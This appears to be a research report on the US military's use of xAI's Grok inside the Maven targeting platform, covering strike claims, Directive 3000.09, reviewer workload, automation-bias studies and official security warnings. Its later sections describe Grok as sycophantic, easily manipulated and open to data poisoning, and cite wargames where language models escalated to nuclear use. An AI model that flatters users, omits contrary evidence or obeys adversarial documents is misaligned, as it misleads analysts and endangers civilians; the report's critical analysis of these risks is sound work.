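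Grok probably gets most of its secret information by looking it up rather than from training. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, the deputy under secretary for research and engineering, said in September that the Pentagon cannot train a model on classified data with computing power from commercial data centres. The Pentagon wants government-owned centres for this training, and Congress was still considering the funding. Mazol's remark also suggests that the xAI data centre in the NAACP case does not train versions of Grok on classified data, though it may train the models that the government versions are based on.

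For lookup, a model is mainly useful for connecting records that different offices keep apart. A phone number in an intercept, a name on a shipping document and a building in a satellite image may sit in three separate databases. An analyst who finds one may never think to search for the others, but a model with access to all three databases can connect them in a minute. It can also connect records wrongly, for instance by treating two men with the same name as one person, and the false link will look like a real finding.

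Some of the barriers between databases are legal. Title 10 of the US Code governs the armed forces, and Title 50 contains much of the law on intelligence. Stanley told Congress that two projects, Open Arsenal and Project GRANT, were speeding up military and intelligence work by "breaking down barriers between Title 10 and Title 50 data". Those barriers slow analysts down, but they also help control who sees sensitive intelligence and for what purpose. That intelligence includes information about Americans that agencies pick up while watching foreigners. Hegseth's word "appropriate" leaves room for limits, but Michigan Public reported no definition.

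Data was flowing into Maven during the war. Stanley testified that his teams had added new sources of signals intelligence and had met requests for commercial data in under 24 hours. The requests came from Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East. He did not tell Congress which of this data was available to language models.

Adding data to a military system does not correct errors in the data it already has. On 28 February, the first day of the campaign against Iran, a missile hit a girls' school in the town of Minab and killed more than 170 people. According to Klare, Central Command found in a preliminary assessment that US intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had long been a school. It is unclear whether AI played any part in the strike, and no public evidence connects Grok to it. But a language model that relies on an outdated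 map will repeat the map's errors, and may add a convincing explanation.

### Maven's users in September 2026

By 22 September 2026, more than 100,000 people were using Maven, up from about 50,000 in January, according to Mazol. He linked the growth to the war with Iran and said the Pentagon was extending the platform to all its commands and to the National Guard Bureau. In March, Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, ordered officials to make Maven a "program of record" by the end of the fiscal year, which gives a system a lasting place in the budget. In 2025, the Pentagon had already raised the ceiling of the Maven contract to more than $1 billion, Harper reports.

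Officials' user counts are hard to reconcile. Stanley told Congress in May that the number of users had grown fourfold and put the total at over 50,000. If Maven already had about 50,000 users in January, as Mazol said, the fourfold growth must cover a longer period or only part of the military.

In the same testimony, Stanley said that Maven and the War Data Platform, the Pentagon's store of military and intelligence data, had cut targeting "from days into seconds", and that the time needed to synchronise targeting in Central Command's region had fallen "from weeks to hours". Both can be true if the first refers to a single step and the second to the whole process of coordinating strikes, but he did not explain the difference.

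None of these figures is a count of Grok's users. Some people may open Maven only to look at a map, and those who query a language model may get an answer from ChatGPT instead.

### Who credited what with the strikes

In court papers, the government's lawyers wrote that during Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran, Grok, "through the Department's Maven Smart Systems", had "enabled U.S. forces" to fire more than 2,000 munitions at "2,000 distinct targets" in 96 hours. They were quoting Stanley, but the quotation begins at the word "enabled", so the lawyers themselves chose Grok as the subject of the sentence.

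Agence France-Presse, which had seen the government's brief, instead wrote that Maven "enabled" the strikes. Its story, published by Space War as *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, then quoted Stanley praising the "greatly increased operational efficiency made possible by the Grok Gov Model". Common Dreams wrote that the Grok model enabled the strikes. Ars Technica's *Trump admin tries to block Clean Air Act lawsuit* said that US forces had used Grok with Maven to help carry them out.

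Maven, the subject in Agence France-Presse's version, was probably the subject of Stanley's original sentence. It would have been odd for him to write that Grok enabled the strikes and then, in the same sentence, present them as proof of what Grok makes possible. The ending makes sense if the sentence moves from Maven to the model inside it. The lawyers' bracketed mention of Maven also looks like an attempt to fit both Maven and Grok into one sentence. Either way, Stanley gave Grok some credit for the strikes, but if Maven was his subject, he gave most of the credit to a platform with many other parts.

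Some outlets described a much larger role for Grok. eWeek ran the headline *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* (2026), although the article says the government did not describe Grok as making battlefield decisions independently. International Business Times UK wrote that the administration had used Grok "to direct thousands of missile strikes", then explained that Maven's tools flag areas of interest for analysts and do not choose targets independently. The summary above *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit* (DiGangi, 2026) says Grok helped "to fire thousands of missiles". The passages that the lawyers and reporters quote from Stanley do not support the words "direct" or "fire".

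### The dates side by side

The campaign began five days after the first reports that xAI had signed, when Claude was still in Maven.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 February | News breaks that xAI has signed an agreement for classified systems. Claude is the only such model there. |
| 27 February | Trump orders agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gives the Pentagon six months to phase it out. |
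| 28 February | Operation Epic Fury begins. |
| 4 March | The first 96 hours of the campaign end. |
| 7 March | Metz reports that the Pentagon is not yet using xAI's technology on classified systems. |
| 17 March | Stanley says it will take more than a month to start moving off the Anthropic products in use in the Iran operations. |
| 8 April | The White House counts more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days. |
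| 14 May | Stanley credits Maven and the War Data Platform with strikes on "upwards of 13,000 targets". |
| 15 June | Stanley connects Grok with the strikes on 2,000 targets. |

The lawyers' memo does not give dates for the 96 hours, and whether Grok was used in the strikes depends on them. If they were the first four days of the war, Grok very probably was not used, because the Pentagon was not yet using it on classified systems three days later. On 3 March, during those four days, Fortune (2026) reported that xAI had reached a deal but did not report that Grok was in use.

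The 96 hours could have come later, but not much later. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, and Stanley gave Congress about the same number in mid-May. There can have been few strikes in between, so the 96 hours almost certainly fell before the second week of April. For Grok to have helped, engineers would have needed to install it in Maven on a classified network, connect it to the data and give users access within about a month of Metz's report. This is possible, because they were working on a replacement for Claude in mid-March and could have run the two models alongside each other.

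The pace of the strikes is weak evidence that the 96 hours fell in the opening days. Two thousand targets in 96 hours is 500 a day, while the average over the first 38 days was about 340. Air campaigns often start with their heaviest strikes, because planners have had months to prepare the first list of targets and want to destroy air defences before the enemy can react. But a heavy week in March could have reached the same pace.

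It is also possible that Metz's information was incomplete. Hegseth had announced in January that leading AI models would soon be on every classified network, and a small group might have been trying Grok in Maven without reporters knowing. But a trial like that seems unlikely to account for two thousand strikes.

In the explanation that best fits the evidence, Stanley took a figure from the opening days, when Maven ran with Claude, and linked it to the model in Maven when he wrote. If so, his sentence could still be literally true of Maven, but it would mislead readers about Grok. Only the Pentagon can settle this, for instance by publishing the dates of the 96 hours and the date Grok was first used to answer a request in Maven.

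### What the number measures

Even with firm dates, the figure would be a poor measure of what Grok contributed. It counts munitions and targets, but not how many weapons hit their targets, how many targets were what the military believed them to be, or how many civilians died. Common Dreams notes that Stanley did not identify any of the 2,000 targets, so outsiders cannot check them.

To credit Grok with the "efficiency" Stanley praised, the Pentagon would also have to show how many targets the same force could have struck with Maven and no language model, or with Claude. The number of aircraft, missiles and crews also limits the pace of an air campaign, as does the number of targets planners prepared before the war. An interviewee told Fortune that the speed and volume of the first strikes were probably "AI-enabled". That is plausible, but the military was using several kinds of AI. On 11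 March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, credited "a variety of advanced AI tools" with sifting data, but Klare does not quote him naming any.

### A statement made for a lawsuit

Stanley wrote his declaration to help the government defeat the NAACP's lawsuit. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents the NAACP, dismissed the government's argument as "vague national security concerns", Ars Technica reports.

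Stanley's oath is a better safeguard against made-up facts than against flattering wording. The government also gave the judge little reason to test his claims, because its lawyers argued that it was entitled to have the case dismissed whatever its reasons, and that a court should not review those reasons.

In his other public statements, Stanley credits Maven. In his testimony to Congress in May, a month before the declaration, he described the campaign at length and never mentioned Grok or xAI. He did not name Anthropic, OpenAI or Palantir either, which makes the omission less significant. In September he again spoke of Maven, which he said had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, and he described this as "using AI at scale," according to Harper.

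xAI has since made a broader claim of its own. In a brief of 12 October, the company told a federal appeals court that the military "relies on Grok for targeting operations in an ongoing military conflict", according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). It did not name the conflict. Elsewhere in the brief it described the Pentagon as a customer that "deploys Grok for active military operations".

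The brief adds less evidence than it seems to. xAI is the defendant in the NAACP's lawsuit, and it cited the declarations filed in the lower court for its statement about targeting, so the claim relies on the government's own account. Still, the company made the claim in the present tense, and the claim is consistent with Michael's September remarks about Maven's users.

Together, the statements make it very likely that Grok was working inside Maven by June 2026 and that the military has used it in targeting. They do not show whether Grok suggested targets, ranked them, summarised reports about them or only drafted paperwork afterwards. No published evidence links Grok to a particular strike, and the dates make it doubtful that it had any part in the 2,000 widely reported strikes.

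## Human control over targeting and the use of force

US policy requires a human decision at some points in a strike and leaves others to software, so it matters whether Grok proposes targets in Maven or only drafts paperwork about them. The military divides a strike into six steps, together called the kill chain: find a possible target, fix its position, track it, decide whether and how to attack it (the "target" step), engage it with a weapon, and assess the damage.

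### What a model could do at each step

The table shows how a language model could help at each step of targeting, using a mobile missile launcher as the example. The Pentagon has not said which of these jobs Grok does. The last column follows the Department of Defense's 2023 policy *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, better known as Directive 3000.09.

| Step | What a language model could do | Human decision under the directive |
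|---|---|---|
| Find | Search overnight reports for signs that a launcher has left its base | None required |
| Fix | Compare an intercept, a satellite image and a patrol report to narrow down its position | None required |
| Track | Summarise new sightings and warn when two reports conflict | None required |
| Target | Rank the launcher against other targets, suggest a weapon and draft the legal paperwork | An operator selects the target, unless the weapon is autonomous |
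| Engage | Draft the strike order | Whoever authorises or operates the weapon must take "appropriate care" and follow the law of war; the weapon may time the shot itself |
| Assess | Read damage reports and recommend a second strike | None required, though a new target needs a new selection |

The directive doesn't require a human decision in the search for a target because it regulates weapons. It excludes "systems that are not weapon systems", and on an ordinary reading this exclusion covers a program that reads reports and ranks launchers. Grok therefore probably falls outside the directive even when it recommends a target, as long as a person passes the recommendation on to a weapon.

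A commander could approve fifty targets in the order Grok ranked them, and a human would still have selected each one. Rules of engagement, the orders that tell forces when they may attack, can require more, such as a senior officer's approval for a strike near a hospital. The military keeps most of these rules secret.

According to *A defense official reveals how AI chatbots could be used for targeting*, the military might ask generative AI to rank a list of targets and recommend which to strike first, with people vetting the result. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, June 2026) describes a more ambitious tool built on software agents.

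Vetting a list catches bad entries but not missing ones. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) mentions the plan to put Grok on military networks and argues that AI increasingly filters the options that reach a commander. If the model omits the only report that casts doubt on a target, the commander has no particular reason to look for it.

### Directive 3000.09

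The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012 and replaced it with the current public version on 25 January 2023. The directive counts a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can select and attack targets without further input, even if an operator supervises it and can stop it.

A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has chosen. It may find, track and prioritise possible targets, and determine when to fire, provided the operator keeps control over the selection. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a particular model of tank does not, because that would let the weapon seek out any tank of that model.

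This distinction can be hard to draw in real operations. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a drone swarm after a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the swarm searches the area for tanks that seem to belong to the original group, it is unclear whether the brigade or the swarm is selecting the targets.

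The same hardware can also fall into different categories depending on how the military uses it. Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole mission alone, according to Just Security, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to attack. That makes it semi-autonomous in use. People outside the Pentagon would describe the operator as "in the loop". *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes definitions under which a human "on the loop" oversees a weapon and can override it, while a weapon with the human "out of the loop" attacks without human input.

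The Pentagon requires both kinds of weapon to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, the United States told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances. For example, a sailor who switches on an automatic gun to shoot down incoming missiles may have exercised enough judgment for the whole attack, since nothing else is likely to be flying at the ship that fast. It would be irresponsible, however, to switch on a gun that picks out people in a crowded street and leave it unattended.

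The phrase sets no minimum time for a decision and does not specify what the person must know. It mainly governs how weapons are designed. Other parts of the directive add more specific requirements. A weapon must show operators clearly what it is doing, stay within the time and area its commander intended, and stop or request instructions if it cannot. The armed services must also certify that operators have had training in the system's limits.

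An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military puts it into use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic, holds the research post, so he would help decide whether a new autonomous weapon enters formal development.

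Before development, the officials check that the design allows for human judgement, accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and has a credible test plan. They also need a preliminary legal review. Before the weapon enters service, they look for test results under realistic conditions, a completed legal review, and evidence that engineers can reprogram the system quickly if it does not behave as intended. If later changes to its algorithms or missions go well beyond what they approved, the weapon must go through both reviews again.

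Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this process, as are supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by shooting at objects such as missiles. The directive does not cover cyber weapons or mines at all. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the directive also does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not ban them. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explained that the 2012 version neither prohibited autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop", a phrase it did not contain. The 2023 revision added ethical principles, a flow chart and a working group to advise the reviewers, but no major new limits on developing such weapons, according to Breaking Defense. Because the directive is the Pentagon's own policy and not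 a statute, the Pentagon can rewrite it without an act of Congress. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review when the need is urgent.

Just Security found no reports that the US military has deployed a fully autonomous weapon for attack, and no Pentagon statement ruling it out. The size of the Pentagon's budget request suggests strong interest in autonomous weapons. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, puts the request at $13.4 billion for 2026, though the systems it covers involve humans to varying degrees.

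### What changed in 2026

Trump's national security memorandum of 5 June gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. No revised text appears to have become public by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued an update without publishing it. The 2023 version is therefore the best available guide to the rules, but it may no longer be in force.

The memorandum gives some idea of what a new version of the directive might contain. Trump asked, in the text the White House published, for "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command and for an annual review of the directive. Commanders stay accountable for lawful use. AI systems must be "controllable", which the memorandum defines as open to monitoring and correction. A system would meet that definition if an officer watched it and stepped in when something went wrong, even without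 approving each attack beforehand.

The memorandum does not mention human judgement over individual strikes, but it requires the Pentagon to ensure that no company can disable an AI system or prevent its use. An update is therefore more likely to reduce suppliers' influence than to give them a role in human control.

An update could also extend the directive to the software that chooses targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes that programs that combine sensor data, select targets and decide when to strike should count as a weapon system in their own right. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House Armed Services Committee wanted the directive to cover mission planning, which Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called a "big change".

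Such an extension would make it hard for the Pentagon to get new models within 30 days of their release, as Hegseth wants. If a new version of Grok counted as a substantial change to a weapon's algorithms, three senior officials would have to approve it twice. The Pentagon would need a faster review for software or a way to decide which updates are minor.

A less visible change to targeting rules may already affect how people work with AI. In April, the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine that opens the way to a larger role for AI in designating targets, according to *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), which relays a Bloomberg report on internal documents. SoftwareSeni's *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* goes further and describes commanders as moving from approving each strike to supervising AI recommendations that they can veto,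 sometimes with only a few seconds to do so.

SoftwareSeni's account needs confirmation, because the software company is summarising someone else's reporting and the Pentagon has not released the doctrine. If the account is right, the difference is serious, because a distracted or overloaded officer would delay a strike that needs approval but allow one that goes ahead unless vetoed.

### How long reviewers had for each target

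Critics of AI targeting often cite the speed of the campaign against Iran. The government put it at 2,000 targets in 96 hours but gave no dates. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reported on 5 March that US forces had hit more than 2,000 targets since the war began. This makes it much more likely that the 96 hours were the war's opening days, before Grok is known to have been on classified systems.

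Over the 96 hours, the forces hit one target every 2.9 minutes on average. A single team checking every target in turn would have that long for each review, but a large headquarters has many teams working in parallel. If 20 teams were on duty around the clock, each would receive a new target about every 58 minutes.

The time also depends on how many targets planners had prepared before the war. The table shows the average time per target for different numbers of teams if targets prepared earlier need no further work.

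| Teams on duty at any moment | All 2,000 targets are new | 1,000 are new | 500 are new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 minutes | 6 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 5 | 14 minutes | 29 minutes | 58 minutes |
| 20 | 58 minutes | 1 hour 55 minutes | 3 hours 50 minutes |
| 50 | 2 hours 24 minutes | 4 hours 48 minutes | 9 hours 36 minutes |

Someone should recheck a prepared target before the strike, because people move and buildings change use. If 1,500 of the targets were already prepared and each needed a ten-minute check, twenty teams would still have about 3 hours and 20 minutes for each of the 500 new ones.

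Averages understate the pace of the busiest periods. Bloomberg reported 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 1.4 minutes. At that rate, twenty teams working in parallel would have had 29 minutes per target, though the first day's targets were the most likely to have been on a list for months.

The tightest limit may be the number of people authorized to approve a strike. If two commanders shared all 2,000 approvals, each would have less than six minutes per target, even if analysts had spent hours preparing the file. That could be enough time to read a good summary and ask a question, but not to re-examine the underlying intelligence, so the commander would rely on the analysts and, increasingly, on the model that wrote the summary.

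The rate of strikes alone does not show how carefully the targets were reviewed. The Pentagon could settle much of the argument by publishing the number of reviewers, the time they spent on new and on prepared targets, and how often they rejected a target. A rejection rate close to zero over thousands of AI recommendations would be worrying, unless earlier checks had already removed the bad ones.

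### Experiments on people who take advice from machines

More review time helps only if reviewers notice the machine's mistakes. Public experiments have mostly tested civilians on simpler tasks than targeting, but several suggest that reviewers can miss these mistakes.

In a 2025 medical study, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to judge its answers critically. Half received ordinary advice, while the others received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

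Doctors given ordinary advice averaged 85% for accuracy, compared with 73% for those who saw the errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Only half the cases contained errors, so the harm in those cases was probably greater than the average suggests. The trial was small, but it suggests that a short training course may not solve the problem. Doctors, like intelligence analysts, have professional expertise they can use to judge the machine's advice.

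An earlier experiment dealt more directly with the decision to fire. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues had more than 500 people identify enemies and civilians in briefly displayed images and decide whether to launch a simulated drone strike. A robot then gave a randomly generated opinion. When the robot disagreed, most people changed their decision, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than chance.

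Those participants had good reason to feel unsure, because the images disappeared quickly and they could not look again, whereas an analyst using Maven can open the original photograph. The findings therefore apply most to situations where there is no way or no time to check.

People do not always defer to AI. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon's 2023 revision of the directive, and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with or without advice from a person or an AI system (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2024). Those with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. People with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew the most.

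This pattern matters for a military that has given more than a million staff access to chatbots in under a year. Many of them will have used AI enough to trust it but not enough to have seen it fail badly. It could help to require analysts to record their own judgement before they see the model's answer, and to add known errors to training exercises. Both measures would take up some of the time that commanders hope to save by using AI.

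### Language models in simulated crises

Stanley's list of Grok's roles includes planning and playing the enemy, so how readily a model escalates could affect the advice officers receive. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, they could choose from actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

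At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the 21 games. No model surrendered or gave way completely, even when losing, although models sometimes reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but far more aggressive when it faced a deadline, so a test without time pressure could be misleading about how a model behaves in an emergency.

Payne's games do not show that the same models would start a nuclear war if someone asked them for advice. He designed the crises and the options, and a model may treat a game as something to win. The study also had no human players for comparison.

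*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared teams drawn from 214 national security experts with teams simulated by language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The simulated teams broadly agreed with the experts but differed significantly on particular actions, and their discussions contained much less disagreement. A planner who asks a model to act out a debate among advisers may therefore get a false impression of consensus.

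*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, tested five language models by having each in turn control all eight nations in a 14-turn simulation. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases one used nuclear weapons. Those models are now several generations old.

None of these studies included Grok or simulated the narrower work of finding and checking targets. They are most relevant to planning tasks, where an officer who receives three courses of action from a model should want to know whether it left out a less violent one.

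### The Minab school strike

The 28 February strike on a girls' school in Minab, which killed more than 170 people, shows how an error can pass through the kill chain even when humans are in charge. According to Central Command's preliminary assessment, US intelligence maps did not show that the building had become a school.

That finding points to a failure in target development, when analysts are supposed to confirm what a building is and who uses it. Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy*, quoted a Pentagon manual's warning that poor target development could have "negative strategic repercussions" for the United States and its allies. The assessment is still preliminary, and public accounts do not establish when anyone last checked the target or whether software helped to select it.

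No public evidence connects Grok to the Minab strike, and a connection is very unlikely because the Pentagon was reportedly still not using Grok on classified systems a week later. Claude was in Maven at the time, but that does not show that it played any part in the strike.

If the outdated map was the cause, a longer review would have helped only if the reviewers had checked other sources. Recent satellite images might have shown a playground, and a local directory might have listed the school. A language model could compare such sources with the target list in minutes and flag the contradiction, but not if it had only the outdated map. Supporters and critics of AI targeting can therefore both cite the case.

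### The dispute over speed and accuracy

At a hearing in Washington on 16 September, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate its results (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) objects to militaries bringing AI into decisions about which targets to choose, how much force to use and how to weigh the expected harm to civilians.

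Those who worry about speed argue that a person can approve a strike without really controlling it, even if no machine fires the weapon. If the model finds and ranks the target, summarises the evidence and estimates the harm, the officer relies on it for almost all the information used to judge the strike. Staying alert for the model's errors also becomes harder the more often it is right.

Military leaders reply that people still decide. Admiral Brad Cooper of Central Command said in March that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot". Retired Lieutenant General Ross Coffman told the journalist Jeff Schogol that the United States is not using AI to replace humans, but that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran aim to do so. Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) describes human judgement as central to targeting in the war with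 Iran.

Supporters also expect better decisions. Trump wrote in the June memorandum that AI can enable "precise operations that minimize harm to civilians". This is plausible because tired analysts miss things, and a model can check every report on a building while a human reads only the latest few. Software that speeds up searching could also leave more time for judgement, but a commander can use that time either to examine each target more carefully or to strike more targets. The pace in Iran shows that the military valued volume, but it is unclear from the published figures whether the time spent on each target rose or fell.

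In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ray Ramos, a former Army Ranger platoon leader, gives an example that complicates both positions. In August 2009, twenty hours into a battle in the mountains of Afghanistan, radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated enemy movement in the same place. Ramos authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

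Ramos thinks AI that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but opposes letting AI make the decision. In close combat, a figure at a window could be hanging out washing or aiming a rifle, and Ramos argues that telling the two apart takes an understanding of intent and context that a pattern-matching machine lacks. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less to confuse them.

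The 2009 error weakens the claim that a human decision is a reliable safeguard, because an experienced officer with trusted people and good equipment made it. It does suggest that a human decision makes responsibility easier to establish, since Ramos told the commander at once who had made the decision. When an officer approves a recommendation from Grok based on a summary by Grok, the law still holds people responsible, but it is harder to say exactly what the officer got wrong.

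Neither side has the evidence to settle the question of accuracy, which would require comparing mistaken identifications and civilian deaths across similar targets, with and without a language model. The Pentagon has published no such comparison for Grok or Claude. Until it does, the experiments give good reason to doubt that human approval is enough. After Minab, there is also good reason to doubt that humans working from bad data would do better without a model.

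### Talks on international rules

Countries began formal discussions of autonomous weapons in 2013, under a treaty that restricts certain conventional weapons. A group of government experts has worked on the subject since 2016, and the UN later set 2026 as its target for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons. Just Security attributes much of the slow progress to disagreement over what the term means. Even close allies use different standards. The Cove, an Australian Army website, points out that Britain asks for "appropriate human oversight" and the United States for "appropriate levels of human judgment".

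On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draw up a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The governments did not decide whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

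The rules may have little effect on how the Pentagon uses Grok. If the experts define an autonomous weapon much as the Pentagon does, the rules will not cover a model that recommends targets to a human, just as Directive 3000.09 probably does not. Anthropic's limit on fully autonomous weapons had the same gap, since it allowed Claude to propose targets for a commander's approval. Decision-support software fits more naturally in the separate UN exchanges on military AI in general, for which Human Rights Watch wrote its June briefing, but governments have not agreed to draft rules there.

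## Warnings about Grok's security and reliability

On 27 February 2026, four days after news of xAI's agreement broke, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials in several parts of the US government had doubts about Grok. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for civilian agencies, considered the model too eager to please and too easy to manipulate. The National Security Agency (NSA), which belongs to the Pentagon, had found security concerns in Grok that it did not find in other models. The Pentagon's chief of responsible AI had written memos about Grok's safety and then left. Trump banned Anthropic's technology on the day the article appeared, which left the Pentagon needing a replacement for Claude.

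### What officials warned about

Wilkins's *Government Insiders Concerned by Musk’s Erratic and Sycophantic Grok Being Deployed* summarises the newspaper's account, which said the GSA considered Grok too sycophantic and too easy to manipulate. *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety*, a statement from Public Citizen, an advocacy group that campaigns against government use of Grok, adds that GSA officials thought the model might conflict with government ethics standards. Anonymous insiders said the concerns reached Ed Forst, the head of the GSA. AllMind's short news digest, *Trump Team Finally Realizes Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Is a Disaster*, reports that a warning from Forst then reached the White House.

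The NSA's review is classified. A 15 March letter to Hegseth from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) quotes the newspaper as saying the agency found "particular security concerns" in Grok, but the quoted passage does not list them. AllMind dates the review to 2024. If that is right, the NSA examined a version of Grok from before the Pentagon's first contract with xAI, and later versions may have fixed the problems or added new ones. A weakness in how xAI protects its own systems could remain through several versions, but it is not publicly known whether the NSA's concerns were about the model or the company.

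People who had reviewed Grok in more recent tests "in the government setting" told the newspaper that it was more susceptible than other models to data poisoning, in which false or manipulated material corrupts a model's training data.

The Pentagon's chief of responsible AI stepped down partly because he felt that safety and governance "had become an afterthought" in the rush to expand AI, according to the newspaper report quoted in the letter. The letter also cites a July 2025 NBC News story in which a former defence employee called xAI a late addition to that month's contracts. NBC wrote that the company lacked the "reputation or track record" that usually leads to such awards.

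| Warning | Evidence behind it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The GSA found Grok too compliant and easy to manipulate | Newspaper report, partly from anonymous insiders | The assessment and its test results |
| The NSA found security concerns specific to Grok | A classified review, described in the press | The concerns themselves and the version reviewed |
| Grok is more open to data poisoning than its rivals | Unnamed people who reviewed it | The tests, the scores and the rival models |
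| The Pentagon's responsible AI chief warned about safety | Internal memos, described in the press | The text of the memos |
| Forst's warning reached the White House | A news digest | Any record of the warning or of a reply |

Two of these warnings therefore rest on documents that outsiders cannot read. Wilkins, Public Citizen and Warren all draw on the same newspaper story, so their agreement does not confirm it independently. Still, the story describes doubts in three offices with different jobs, which makes it less likely that one disgruntled group was behind them all.

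### The GSA's earlier approval of Grok 4

Five months before the newspaper's report, the GSA had cleared Grok for government use. With help from the agency's data scientists, its AI safety team tested Grok 3 and Grok 4 for systematic bias, tried to reproduce safety problems that users had reported, and looked for their cause. The office of the GSA's chief data officer then allowed agencies to use Grok 4 within the safety team's guidelines, according to an official cited in FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*. In September 2025 the GSA agreed to offer the model to federal agencies for 42 cents.

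The approval and the later reports could both be accurate, although they seem to conflict. The GSA approved Grok 4 "within" guidelines that it did not publish, which may have ruled out sensitive uses. The warning probably came later than the approval. Forst was still a nominee when he appeared before the Senate that autumn, FedScoop reported, so he could not yet have raised concerns as head of the agency. The GSA may have tested the model further by the time he raised them. The official had said that the agency was "continuously monitoring" Grok.

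The GSA also runs USAi, a platform where agencies can try out models. Before adding a model, the GSA checks it for unsafe output such as hate speech, measures how well it answers questions, and has testers try to make it misbehave, according to FedScoop reporter Nazzaro. When the GSA announced its deal with xAI, USAi had models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, but not Grok. A spokesperson had said a month earlier that a model's absence did not mean it was excluded.

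### Sycophancy and manipulation

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, even when that makes its answers less accurate. Suppose an analyst suspects that a warehouse holds missiles and asks Grok for the evidence. A sycophantic model might list four reports that fit the theory and leave out the one that describes trucks delivering flour. The analyst would then pass on a stronger conclusion than the evidence supports.

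Secrecy makes such an error harder to catch. If a chatbot confirms a user's mistaken view of a public company, many people know enough to object, but an assessment based on a secret source may have only a few readers, who may all share the same assumption. A junior officer may also hesitate to question an answer that supports a commander's plan.

A test that only counts refusals will miss most sycophancy. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) scored 8,830 answers from eight variants of Google's Gemini. Whether a model refused or complied explained only 29% of the variation in sycophancy scores. More sycophantic answers also tended to be less truthful, with a correlation of 0.40, where 1 is perfect. The study did not include Grok, but the same measurement problem would affect any model.

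Compliance also makes a model easier to manipulate. People can trick AI systems into giving biased answers or disclosing sensitive information, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Someone other than the user can do this. Intelligence agencies collect documents written by their adversaries, who have a reason to mislead a model that reads them. Ordinary chatbot users face this risk too, but rarely from a foreign intelligence service.

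### Corrupted data

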